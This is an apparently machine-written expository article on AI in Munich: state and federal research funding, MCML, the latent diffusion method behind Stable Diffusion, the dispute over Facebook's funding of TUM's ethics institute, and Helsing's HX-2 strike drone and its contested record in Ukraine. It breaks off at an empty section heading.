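# AI in Munich: research, defence companies, safety groups and court rulings

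## Publicly funded AI research in Munich

Munich, the capital of Bavaria, is one of Germany's main centres of work on artificial intelligence. Two large public universities do most of the research. Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) teaches a wide range of subjects, including medicine and law. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) concentrates on engineering and the sciences, though it also houses an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, which started in 2019 with money from Facebook. The city also has defence companies that put AI into drones, a yearly security conference, some small AI safety groups, and courts that have ruled on how AI companies may use songs.

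Most of this work concerns models. A model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In training, a computer runs the calculation on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for millions or billions of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine the output for any new input. Anyone with the file of weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

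Bavaria, the federal government and the EU share the power to regulate and fund AI in Munich. Bavaria makes its own police law and runs its own universities. The federal government is responsible for defence, and it makes copyright law within limits that the EU sets. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not follow this division of powers, and Bavaria has resisted it. Fabian Mehring, the state's digital minister, described the dispute in *Bayerische KI-Sicherheitsstrategie* (Mehring, 2025), a written reply to a member of the state parliament. In October 2025 Bavaria told the federal government that it had no power to legislate on federal supervision of AI in state authorities, and called for a moratorium on the whole Act until lawmakers had fixed its defects.

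### The Hightech Agenda

Universities are the state's responsibility, so the Bavarian government has the main say over how many AI researchers Munich employs. It acts through the Hightech Agenda, a research and technology programme that Markus Söder, the head of the state government, announced in October 2019. Söder's first figure was €2 billion, which Bavaria's universities of applied sciences welcomed in a press release, idw's *Die bayerischen Hochschulen (HAW) begrüßen die weitreichenden Ankündigungen der Hightech Agenda Bayern* (2019). A later speech by the state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung) put the sum at €3.5 billion. In its official description, *Hightech Agenda Bayern*, the government gives a total of about €5.5 billion, including an extension called Hightech Agenda Plus, and promises 1,000 new professorships and 13,000 new student places.

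AI was one of several priorities in the Hightech Agenda Bayern. The May 2020 plan included an AI centre in Munich, smaller nodes in Würzburg, Erlangen-Nuremberg and Ingolstadt, and 50 AI professorships for which universities had to compete (idw, *Zwölf bayerische HAWs erfolgreich im KI-Wettbewerb im Rahmen der Hightech Agenda Bayern*, 2020). By December 2025 the agenda had created 134 AI professorships across the state, according to Mehring, and the science ministry had spent about €360 million on its AI measures since 2020. The economics ministry spent another €154.3 million between 2020 and 2024 on AI at research institutes outside the universities.

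Totals for the whole programme differ. In June 2026 Claudia Köhler, a Green member of the state parliament, asked the government which of four was correct. Söder had given figures of €7 billion and roughly €6 billion at different times, the official website listed €5.5 billion, and Köhler's own addition of the budgets from 2020 to 2027 came to €5.17 billion. The science ministry replied, in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 09.06.2026* (2026), that the totals cover different periods. The website's figure runs to 2027, when the current agreement with the universities ends, and the larger ones project the spending further ahead. This explains Söder's figures but does not obviously explain the €330 million difference between the website's total and Köhler's, since both run to 2027. The €360 million for AI measures would be about 7 per cent of the lowest total,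 though the periods do not match exactly.

The agenda's posts and spending can be counted, but its effect on the quality of Munich's AI research is hard to isolate, because the same researchers also draw on federal and European grants and we can't observe Bavaria without the agenda. In a press release from TUM (2023), Markus Blume, the science minister, called the state "one of the top three AI regions in the world" but didn't mention any ranking. The state's auditors have examined one measurable part, a special scheme to put up 20 modular university buildings within two years for €185 million. In the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Der Bayerische Oberste Rechnungshof legt Jahresbericht 2026 vor* (2026), they found that the scheme had missed its deadlines and saved no money. The buildings, meant only for temporary use, cost more than comparable state projects.

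Parliament and the auditors can check what Bavaria spent on AI, but the state has no record of how much of it paid for safety work. Florian von Brunn, a Social Democrat in the state parliament, had asked for that share and for a comparison with the one third that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has called for. Mehring had no breakdown. The science ministry gives the universities their basic funding, but academic freedom leaves each university to choose the subjects of its professorships. Only the justice ministry offered a figure, €55,347 for security research out of one contract worth €79,067, but according to the same reply, none of the ministry's projects included money specifically for AI safety research.

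### The Munich Center for Machine Learning

LMU and TUM do much of their joint AI research through the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML). They founded it in August 2018 as one of six national competence centres for AI, according to the Munich Data Science Institute's *Munich Center for Machine Learning*. The federal research ministry initially gave it temporary project funding. After a favourable evaluation in 2022, the federal and Bavarian governments made the funding permanent. Munich's share is €19.6 million a year, out of up to €100 million for all the permanent centres, according to LMU's *Great success for AI research in Munich* (2022). The permanence may matter as much to research groups as the amount, since a doctorate takes several years and a project grant can run out partway through.

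The centre works in three areas: the mathematical and statistical foundations of machine learning; perception, vision and language; and applications in fields such as medicine, physics and the social sciences. It had more than 50 research groups in 2022. Albrecht, in *Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML)*, gives a later count of around 60 professors and over 330 junior researchers. Almost a third of those professors are involved in the Hightech Agenda's AI professorships, so Bavaria supports the centre through both its budget and its staff. Wikipedia's *Munich Center for Machine Learning* puts the staff at about 600, which probably includes people Albrecht left out.

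MCML researchers had 47 papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI conferences, including 38 in the main programme. Some of the centre's recent work aims to make models output estimates of their uncertainty. In November 2026 MCML presented probly, a software package by Paul Hofman, Eyke Hüllermeier and others that adds such estimates to existing models. Groups led by David Rügamer and Bernd Bischl presented research on uncertainty in language models at ICLR 2025, another large conference.

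A single probability can describe two different situations. Suppose five versions of a model, trained from different random starting points, each estimate the chance that a scan shows a tumour. If all five return 50 per cent, they agree that the scan is ambiguous, and more training data would probably not help. If they return 5, 5, 50, 95 and 95 per cent, the average is still 50, but the disagreement suggests that the training data held too few similar cases. A standard way to distinguish the two situations is to measure uncertainty in bits, where an even chance counts as one bit. The averaged forecast has one bit of uncertainty in both situations. The individual forecasts average one bit in the first situation but only 0.43 in the second. The difference of 0.57 bits measures the disagreement, and a hospital could use it to decide which scans a doctor must look at first.

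TUM and LMU also run relAI, a graduate school for reliable AI that receives funding from the German Academic Exchange Service. It opened in July 2023 with eight master's students and 20 doctoral candidates.

### Latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion

The best-known AI result from Munich is the method behind Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI released in 2022. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described the method in December 2021 in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. The five authors came out of CompVis, the computer vision group that Björn Ommer had led in Heidelberg and moved to LMU in 2021.

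Rombach and colleagues started with the diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. To train one, engineers add random noise to images and teach a network to remove it. Given pure noise, the trained network can then produce a new image step by step. Such models already produced excellent images in 2021, but they processed every pixel at every step. Training the strongest of them took between 150 and 1,000 days of computing on a V100, a graphics chip of the time, and generating 50,000 sample images took about five days on the newer A100. Much of that computation went into fine detail that no viewer would notice. The researchers therefore used one network to compress the images and another to perform the diffusion on the compressed version, which they called the latent.

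The encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, with each side shortened by the same factor, and a decoder turns the grid back into pixels. The two networks are trained together. Training penalises visible differences between the original and the reconstruction, and prevents blur by using a third network that learns to tell real image patches from reconstructed ones. The design built on earlier work by the same group in Heidelberg.

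In Stable Diffusion the factor is 8. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three values per pixel, or 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values. Its latent is a 64 by 64 grid with four values at each position, or 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values. The diffusion network therefore processes 48 times fewer values at each step.

Next comes the noise. For each training image the computer encodes the picture as a latent z, picks a step t at random, and mixes in the amount of noise ε that belongs to that step. The result is a noisy latent z_t. The diffusion network, written ε_θ, receives z_t and t and has to estimate the noise. Training adjusts the weights θ so as to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

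‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(y))‖²

It is the squared distance between the added noise and the network's estimate of it. The remaining term, τ_θ(y), is the list of vectors that a text network produces from the caption y, roughly one for each word or part of a word.

The caption enters the diffusion network through a mechanism called cross-attention. In several layers, each position in the image grid produces a query vector, and each piece of the caption produces a key and a value. The computer compares each query with all the keys, converts the matches into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values into that position in those proportions. With the caption "a red cube beside a lamp", positions where the cube is forming can draw mostly on "red" and "cube", and other positions on "lamp".

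To make a new picture, the computer fills a latent with random noise, removes a little of the estimated noise in each of about 200 steps, and then runs the decoder once. To improve the match with the text, it runs the network twice at each step, once with the caption and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates.

Image generators are usually judged by FID, which measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, with lower scores being better. The technique with two estimates lowered the text-to-image model's FID from 23.31 to 12.63 on a standard set of captioned photographs. This was slightly worse than GLIDE (12.24) and Make-A-Scene (11.84), but those models had 6 billion and 4 billion parameters, while the model of Rombach and colleagues had 1.45 billion.

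Latents sped up training, but by far less than a factor of 48. In a test on filling in missing parts of images at a compression factor of 4, one pass through the training data took 20.7 hours with pixels and between 6.7 and 7.7 hours with latents. The latent versions also had clearly better FID scores. The group tried compression factors from 1 (no compression) to 32 and found that 4 to 16 worked best. Lower factors made training slow, and at 32 the encoder discarded too much of the image.

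Rombach and colleagues acknowledged that their method was still slower than the older image generators known as GANs, and that the detail lost in compression could matter where every pixel has to be right. They warned that cheaper image generation would also make deepfakes cheaper, and that deepfakes disproportionately harm women. They also noted that generative models can reveal their training data, and that nobody yet fully understood how far this applied to diffusion models of images.

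Turning this paper into Stable Diffusion took partners outside the university. CompVis supplied the method, the code and several of the people. Patrick Esser, one of the paper's five authors, was by then working at Runway, a New York video software company, and developed the model together with Rombach. Stability AI, a London start-up, paid for the computing, about 150,000 hours on A100 chips. The training images came through LAION, a German non-profit that publishes lists of links to captioned pictures on the web. The paper's own text-to-image model had used a list of 400 million image-caption pairs, and Stable Diffusion used selections from a later list of more than five billion. The developers also replaced their own network for reading captions with one that OpenAI had trained. They published the weights in August 2022, and people could run the model on a good home computer.

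Most of the public money behind the method did not come from Bavaria. In the paper, Rombach and colleagues thank the federal economics ministry, which supported them through a project on safe AI for automated driving, and the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of university research. They do not mention the Hightech Agenda. LMU paid salaries with state money, but counting Stable Diffusion among the agenda's results would be a stretch.

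Ommer stayed at LMU. His four co-authors all worked for Stability AI for a time, then left in 2024 and started Black Forest Labs with former colleagues. The company is based in Freiburg, in the neighbouring state of Baden-Württemberg. Stability AI's *SDXL* (2023) kept the latent method and improved on it. Stable Diffusion 3 followed in 2024 and replaced the older denoising network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Black Forest Labs released its own family of models, FLUX, in August 2024 and a second generation in November 2025. The original Stable Diffusion is long out of date, but the FLUX models still separate compression from generation and remove noise from a compressed image.

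### The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre

The large computers needed for work on this scale are in Garching, just north of Munich, at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities. The centre serves the Munich universities and, as part of the national Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, research projects from all over Germany. Söder helped to switch on its large machine, SuperMUC-NG, in September 2018 (LRZ, 2018). The successor, Blue Lion, should start work in early 2027 and run 30 times as fast, with uses from astrophysics to the study of culture, according to the announcement on Business Wire. It will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and cost some €250 million, including the first years of operation, according to GTAI's *American IT Giants to Build Munich Supercomputer* (2025). Söder had already attended an inauguration by June 2026, but that July the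 centre's head, Dieter Kranzlmüller, still presented Blue Lion as the next machine in his slides, *The Blue Swan AI Gigafactory* (2026). Since February 2026 the LRZ has also had a quantum computer for researchers from Germany and the rest of Europe (EuroHPC JU, *Inauguration of Euro-Q-Exa*, 2026). Kranzlmüller's slides also describe a much larger plan, Blue Swan, a Bavarian bid for one of the AI "gigafactories" that the EU wants built. It would stand on a former American base in Schweinfurt, in northern Bavaria, and draw 223 megawatts in its first phase. Besides researchers, its users would include industry, government, defence companies and the intelligence services, according to Kranzlmüller, who gives battlefield simulation as one possible use.

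## The Facebook-funded ethics institute and Munich's AI governance and safety groups

Governments pay for most of Munich's AI research, but in January 2019 Facebook promised the new TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) $7.5 million, about €6.5 million, over five years. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, confirmed the gift at a technology conference in Munich, according to IEAI's *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Christoph Lütge, who had held TUM's chair of business ethics since 2010, became its head. The institute presented its first projects at its official opening that October, on subjects from self-driving cars to regulation, according to AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019).

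Facebook was an obvious subject for such an institute. In 2018 it had admitted that Cambridge Analytica, a British data firm, had access to the data of up to 87 million users, and Facebook's algorithms determined which posts billions of people saw. Julia Powles, a technology law scholar at the University of Western Australia, thought some of the hardest ethical problems in AI lay with Facebook. She told Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new*, that it was "smart strategy" for the company to pay for research that helped to insulate its business model.

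### The assurances and the contract

TUM and Facebook both stressed the institute's independence. TUM wrote in its announcement that Facebook supported the institute "without further specifications". A Facebook spokesperson told Williams that the institute would not have to report to the company on what it chose to study or publish. But in the company's own announcement, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Facebook director Quiñonero Candela offered "an industry perspective on academic research proposals". A TUM spokesperson replied that researchers could ignore the advice and that nobody from Facebook would sit on the advisory boards.

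Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, twice asked the state government about the deal. In January 2019 the science ministry answered that Facebook had set no requirements and could have no influence, and that an independent international advisory board would protect the research agenda (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019*, 2019). In July Osgyan asked for the wording of the contract. The ministry repeated its assurance but admitted that it did not have the text and was relying on what TUM had told it and on the university's codes of conduct for research and fundraising (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019).

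The federal government told members of the Left party that it had no details of the agreement, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019). It added that universities decide for themselves whether to accept private money, within limits set by state law.

The press revealed the contract's terms. Christian Kreiß, a professor at Aalen University, described them in *Ein vielsagender geheimer Vertrag mit Facebook*, an article in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. Facebook could stop paying after the first $1.5 million without giving reasons, and TUM needed Facebook's written approval to appoint a different head. According to Kayser-Bril's *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that Facebook could withhold money from year to year if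 it disliked the institute's personnel. The two accounts differ slightly but are compatible, since Facebook's right to stop paying without giving reasons would let it do so over personnel.

The reported terms did not specify what the institute should study, so TUM could fairly say that Facebook had made no "specifications" about research. But at the opening, AIwire reported that the donation was free of any conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a right to approve the institute's head. The ministry, which had not read the contract, went furthest by ruling out all influence.

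### The right to stop paying

After Facebook had paid $1.5 million, the remaining $6 million, or 80 per cent of the grant, depended on its goodwill. This could affect research even if nobody at Facebook ever made a threat. Suppose the institute is choosing between a study of how Facebook ranks posts and a study of diagnostic software in hospitals. Only the Facebook study could lose the institute the rest of the grant, by producing an unwelcome result. A head who wants to keep the staff employed therefore has a reason to prefer the hospital study, and no outsider would notice.

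*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) describes the same mechanism at North American universities. It covers tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and counts them as working on AI ethics if they have at least one recent paper on the ethics or social effects of AI. Of that group, 58 per cent looked to large technology companies for money. The figure measures how many researchers were exposed to such pressure, not how many gave in to it.

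Research funders often tie a grant to a named leader, and most grants come up for review at some point. Lütge already had a chair, so Facebook could not have ended his career. Stopping payment after a critical study would probably have brought Facebook worse publicity than the study itself. But a public research council is not usually the subject of the research it funds, and it normally has to give reasons for ending a grant. Fear of bad publicity protects researchers only when outsiders know the grant's terms, and in July 2019 even the science ministry did not know them.

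The clause about the head may matter more than the one about the money, because a head chooses projects and hires staff. TUM could not replace Lütge with a harsher critic of Facebook unless Facebook agreed. This doesn't mean that Lütge was biased, but Facebook could keep a head whose views it knew, and would then have had little need to interfere. *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, 2021) cites an anonymous researcher who described this approach, saying that companies look for uncritical academics, preferably with political connections, who may already share their views.

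Kayser-Bril gives the example of the carmaker Studebaker, which in 1925 paid for a research bureau on street traffic and made Miller McClintock, the leading American expert, its director. McClintock had argued for limits on car use but, after taking the post, called for more and larger roads. Studebaker probably never interfered in the research. One case can't show how often this happens, and people change their minds for other reasons, but this one shows why a promise not to interfere may not be enough.

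Lütge defended the arrangement in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He said there were "clear statements" on paper that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked. It would hire doctoral students and postdocs on temporary contracts instead of creating permanent professorships, so it would be under less pressure to win a second grant.

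Temporary posts made TUM less dependent on a second grant, because the university would not have to find salaries for new professors when the first one ended and could let the institute shrink. The researchers, however, became more dependent on the first grant. A doctorate takes several years, so a student who started in 2019 was counting on instalments that Facebook had not yet paid. Temporary researchers also need another job soon, perhaps at a technology company. Lütge was talking about a renewal after five years, but the reported clause let Facebook stop after the first instalment. Facebook could have removed much of the problem by paying the whole sum at the start.

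Publishing the contract would have helped too. Gärditz (2019) wrote a legal opinion on industry funding and academic freedom for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organisation. It covers what universities and private funders must watch for in such agreements, and how outsiders can force disclosure. An earlier dispute in Mainz, which also involved Kreiß, prompted the opinion.

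### Ethics washing

Critics also accused Facebook of ethics washing, which means supporting ethics work to look responsible or stave off regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the EU's expert panel on AI, made the charge at a conference of university leaders in April 2019. He argued in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) that companies were cultivating ethical debates to delay laws, and that TUM had done "great damage to its reputation" by taking the money.

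Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues distinguish ethics washing from the steering of research in *When There's no Fun in Funding*. Ethics washing means using a collaboration to draw attention away from a problem with the sponsor. A funder steers research when academics adopt its questions in place of their own. The distinction matters in Munich because most of the assurances were about steering, and an institute that is free to study whatever it likes can still improve its sponsor's image.

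Much of that benefit comes on the day of the announcement, before anyone has done any research. Köver (2019), in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, called the grant successful marketing and a fairly cheap image campaign, and noted that major German news outlets had reported Facebook's commitment to ethics as soon as Sandberg announced it.

Lütge spoke of a "win-win situation" and argued that a better reputation for Facebook was acceptable if the research made algorithms fairer or safer. On this view, the ethics of the grant depend on its outcome rather than Facebook's motive. He added that Facebook could not hand over the money and ignore the findings. This standard is fair but demanding, because his defence then depends on whether Facebook changed its products in response to the institute's work, and there is no well-known example of such a change.

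Facebook's motive is unclear. The company declined to comment on Metzinger's accusation, and Lütge maintained that Facebook was happy to accept government oversight. If it hoped to hold off regulation in Europe, it failed, since the EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 and the AI Act in 2024.

Magnus Rattray, who directed the University of Manchester's data science institute, preferred that technology companies pay tax and governments fund the ethics centres. Germany could have afforded this. The 2019 federal budget set aside €500 million to strengthen the national AI strategy over several years. Facebook's grant is less than 2 per cent of what Bavaria's science ministry spent on its AI measures between 2020 and late 2025.

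### The institute's research

Critics have not identified any finding by the institute that Facebook changed. Clarke and colleagues interviewed researchers at several European institutes funded by large technology companies, and the researchers reported no open pressure to soften criticism. Such statements are weak evidence, because researchers have reasons to defend their employers and may not notice a gradual influence. But an influence that nobody can detect is also hard to disprove. A fair test would compare the institute's subjects and conclusions with those of similar institutes that take no company money.

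One of its better-known projects was about self-driving cars. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of TUM, with support from the institute, published *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* in 2023. A self-driving car constantly chooses between possible paths, and each path carries some danger for the people nearby. For every path and every person, the software estimates the probability p of a collision and the harm H that it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk to that person is then

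R = p × H

The software combines several principles when it compares paths, including low total risk, equal distribution of risk and protection for whoever would be worst off. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.008 and the car's passenger none, while another gives the cyclist 0.004 and the passenger 0.005. The first path has the lower total, 0.008 against 0.009, but the second divides the risk almost equally. Which path the car takes depends on how much weight the engineers give each principle. The researchers tested the software in 2,000 simulated traffic situations and published the code.

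Facebook doesn't make cars, and it is hard to see how it would profit from any particular result here. The project does illustrate a different concern, raised by Tommaso Valletti, formerly the European Commission's chief competition economist, who told Clarke and colleagues that companies can influence "the kind of questions you ask yourself" as well as the results. Herzog and colleagues use self-driving cars as their example, because research on using them responsibly can displace the question of whether we need them at all. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that companies that fund research and major conferences amplify some voices across the field at the expense of others, even if no individual scholar changes a conclusion.

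A simpler explanation for the institute's choice of subject is that Lütge had served on the federal government's ethics commission on automated driving before the grant was announced, and that TUM is strong in automotive engineering. The institute might well have done the same research with public money.

Facebook's five years of funding should have run out in 2024, and it is unclear who has paid for the institute since. Lütge had said at the start that it was looking for other backers. The institute was still active in November 2026, when IEAI's *Psyche.AI* listed hubs on finance and on "Space and Defense AI" alongside the hub named in its title. It publishes research briefs, white papers and annual reports, and its conference on responsible AI took place in 2021 and 2023, with another edition for 2026.

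### Other governance and safety groups

TUM also works on AI ethics with the Munich School of Philosophy and the University of Augsburg through the Center for Responsible AI Technologies. Its pilot project, MedAIcine, examines the use of AI in medical imaging. Another project looks at how AI changes working conditions in factories.

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, an organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under a draft of the law. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40 per cent. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, while the European Commission had expected 5 to 15 per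 cent. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement or product safety. The systems were not a random sample, and lawmakers later added exemptions, so the percentages do not apply directly to the final Act.

appliedAI, which produced the study, also had an interest in the subject, because it works with companies that would have to bear the costs of the high-risk rules. It grew out of UnternehmerTUM, the university's centre for start-ups, and became a joint venture with a foundation behind an AI park in Heilbronn. Its interest is no reason to dismiss the finding that the draft was unclear, which other lawyers could check case by case. A foundation in Heilbronn also supports appliedAI's non-profit arm, which held a public evening in Munich in October 2026 on the ethics of AI in robots and other physical machines, titled *Comparing Notes on Trustworthy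 AI* (appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026).

Two other bodies work closer to government. The TUM Think Tank brings researchers together with officials, companies and civil society to work on technology policy, including rules for generative AI. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), part of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities, runs the Digitalbarometer, a population survey that has included questions about AI use.

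Munich's groups for AI safety and effective altruism are much smaller. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money, and many of its members consider advanced AI one of the most serious risks. There is little public information about the groups at TUM and LMU, especially about their funding, research and members' later careers, so it is hard to judge what difference they have made.

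## Helsing, Munich's drone makers and the Munich Security Conference

Private investors have put far more money into military AI in Munich than into AI ethics or safety. Facebook's grant to TUM equals about 0.4 per cent of the $1.8 billion that Helsing, a maker of military software and drones, raised in July 2026. Gundbert Scherf, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler founded the company in 2021. Scherf had worked in the German defence ministry, Reil had run a video game company, and Köhler was a machine-learning engineer. Helsing's software combines data from drones, radar, satellites and cameras into one picture of the battlefield (Dina, 2026, *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*). The company later also began to build drones and aircraft.

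### Daniel Ek and the funding rounds

Helsing's first large investor was Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify. In November 2021 Ek's investment firm, Prima Materia, supplied €100 million of a €102.5 million funding round, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Daniel Ek poured €100m into Helsing AI last year*. The deal valued the company at just over €400 million and gave Ek a seat on its board.

Some musicians called for a boycott of Spotify that year. The dispute grew much larger in June 2025, when Prima Materia led another funding round, worth €600 million. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deerhoof, King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and other bands removed their songs, all citing Ek's ties to Helsing. Spotify replied that the two companies were "totally separate". That is true, but it hardly answers musicians who object to Ek investing a fortune that came largely from Spotify. Some campaigners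 also claimed that Israel used Helsing's technology in Gaza. Helsing denied this in a statement carried by GMX, and *Behind the Spotify boycott*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union, treats the link to Israel as misinformation. Ek stepped down as Spotify's chief executive in January 2026 and is still co-chairman of Helsing.

The June 2025 round valued Helsing at €12 billion, and the July 2026 round at $18 billion. Helsing (2026) named ten investors in the latest round. Eight are American, including JPMorganChase, Lightspeed and a Goldman Sachs fund, and the other two are a Canadian pension fund and Plural, a European venture firm. Dina pointed out that a company selling "sovereignty" to European governments had raised much of its money in the United States.

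Helsing responds that it "remains predominantly European-owned". An unnamed person familiar with the deal put the European share at roughly 80 per cent, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Europe's Defense AI Giant Helsing Funding Nears $1.2B at $18B Valuation*. American investment in the July round is compatible with mainly European ownership. If the $18 billion valuation includes the new money, as such valuations usually do, the July investors together bought only a tenth of the company. Helsing did not disclose how much each investor paid, so the exact American share of the round is unknown.

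### The HX-2 strike drone

Helsing's best-known product is the HX-2, an electric strike drone (or loitering munition) that searches for a target and destroys itself when it hits. Helsing says it weighs 12 kg, carries a payload of up to 4 kg and has a range of 100 km. Its software is meant mainly to overcome jamming, the radio interference that both armies in Ukraine use to block satellite navigation and cut the link between a drone and its pilot.

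Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* describes three functions of the drone's software. To navigate, it compares hundreds of terrain features from a downward-facing camera with a stored map to work out where the drone is. To recognise targets, it detects objects in the camera picture and classifies them, for example as a tank. In the last part of the flight, it tracks the chosen target and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails.

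In UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, Köhler explained how an HX-2 attack proceeds. A reconnaissance team reports a target's coordinates and a short description. The operator launches the drone, which flies to the area and looks for an object matching the description. The operator then confirms or rejects what it has found. If the operator confirms it, the drone attacks on its own. Köhler considers the last three seconds the hardest because the software has to correct for wind, speed and a moving target at the same time.

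A person therefore decides only whether this particular object is the right one to attack. According to Calibre Defence, Helsing could technically let the software decide this too, but leaves it to people for ethical reasons and because Western armies demand it. The operator needs a working link until they confirm the target. After that the drone can continue without one, but an operator who has lost the link can't call off the attack.

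### The record in Ukraine

The German government has paid for the two Helsing drone models that Ukraine has received. The first order, in 2024, was for 4,000 of the HF-1, a simpler drone that Helsing developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer. By July 2025 the company had delivered 1,950 and said that Ukraine had used "several hundred". In early 2025 it announced a further 6,000 drones, all HX-2s.

The most damaging account came from a German defence ministry presentation of November 2025, which Bloomberg obtained and Kyiv Post summarised. According to the presentation, about 40 per cent of the delivered HF-1s were still in storage, and Helsing and its customers were converting the rest of the order to HX-2s. In front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment, only 25 per cent of the HX-2s launched. Both models also lacked the components for the AI functions they were supposed to have. If this is right,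 the early results are weak evidence of how well Helsing's AI works, because the drones were flying without it.

Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected many of the findings, including the high failure rate at launch. The ministry said its management had neither reviewed nor approved the document. Helsing said in a longer reply that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2 and that it was delivering several hundred a month, according to Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*.

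Reported hit rates for the HX-2 differ widely. Helsing reported rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Kohanets and Frolova write in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that Carsten Breuer, Germany's top general, spoke of more than 90 per cent in German tests. But a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry recorded five hits in 14 uses, or 36 per cent. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which relays a report in the German newspaper of that name, lists unstable video, weak target acquisition and awkward touch controls as causes of the misses, and attributes few of them to Russian air defences.

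Fourteen attempts are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, the result is consistent with a true rate of about 13 to 65 per cent, but not with 90 per cent. A drone with a 90 per cent hit rate would score five or fewer hits in only about one in 800,000 sets of 14 attempts. Breuer's figure and the Ukrainian one could both be correct, but then results from a German test range would be a poor predictor of performance at the front.

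*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, describes an HX-2 mission that DW reporters watched near Pokrovsk in March 2026. The motor failed to start at first, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. After takeoff, clouds moved in, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew aborted the mission. On the next flight, with no reporter present, the crew hit a truck, and they later showed DW the video. The target recognition was evidently working by then, since the commander said the drone could identify targets independently, although it could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed.

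The same unit was fairly positive about Helsing. Its senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, said that the HF-1 had also started badly, but that the company had listened to complaints and the drone now hit more than half of its targets in the area. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front so far for a fundamental assessment, and did not answer a question about the drone's current hit rate. The company was more cautious than in January, when it had called the front-line tests successful.

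### The German army's contracts

On 25 February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, approved contracts worth €268 million each for the HX-2 and for the Virtus, a similar drone from the Berlin company Stark Defence. Lawmakers added reporting duties and clauses that let the government cancel if a drone fails its tests, according to Defense News (2026). Connor and Shelton (2026) report in *Germany news* that the Greens and the Left criticised the deal, mainly because the American investor Peter Thiel owns part of Stark.

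The committee also capped purchases at €1 billion per manufacturer and required another vote before the ministry could spend more. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts Helsing's first order at 4,300 drones. That would come to about €62,000 each, including whatever training and support the contract covers. The number of drones is hard to confirm because it was blacked out in the procurement papers that the Financial Times obtained, according to Resilience Media.

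In November 2026 the HX-2 passed tests with live warheads at the army's range in Meppen. The procurement office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit, according to Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026). Until the drone completes its qualification, Germany's firm orders cover only the munitions needed for testing, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Parliament can therefore stop the money, though outsiders have no test data to judge whether it should. The army wants the first drones for training before the end of the year and plans to equip its brigade in Lithuania in 2027.

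### Centaur and the CA-1 Europa

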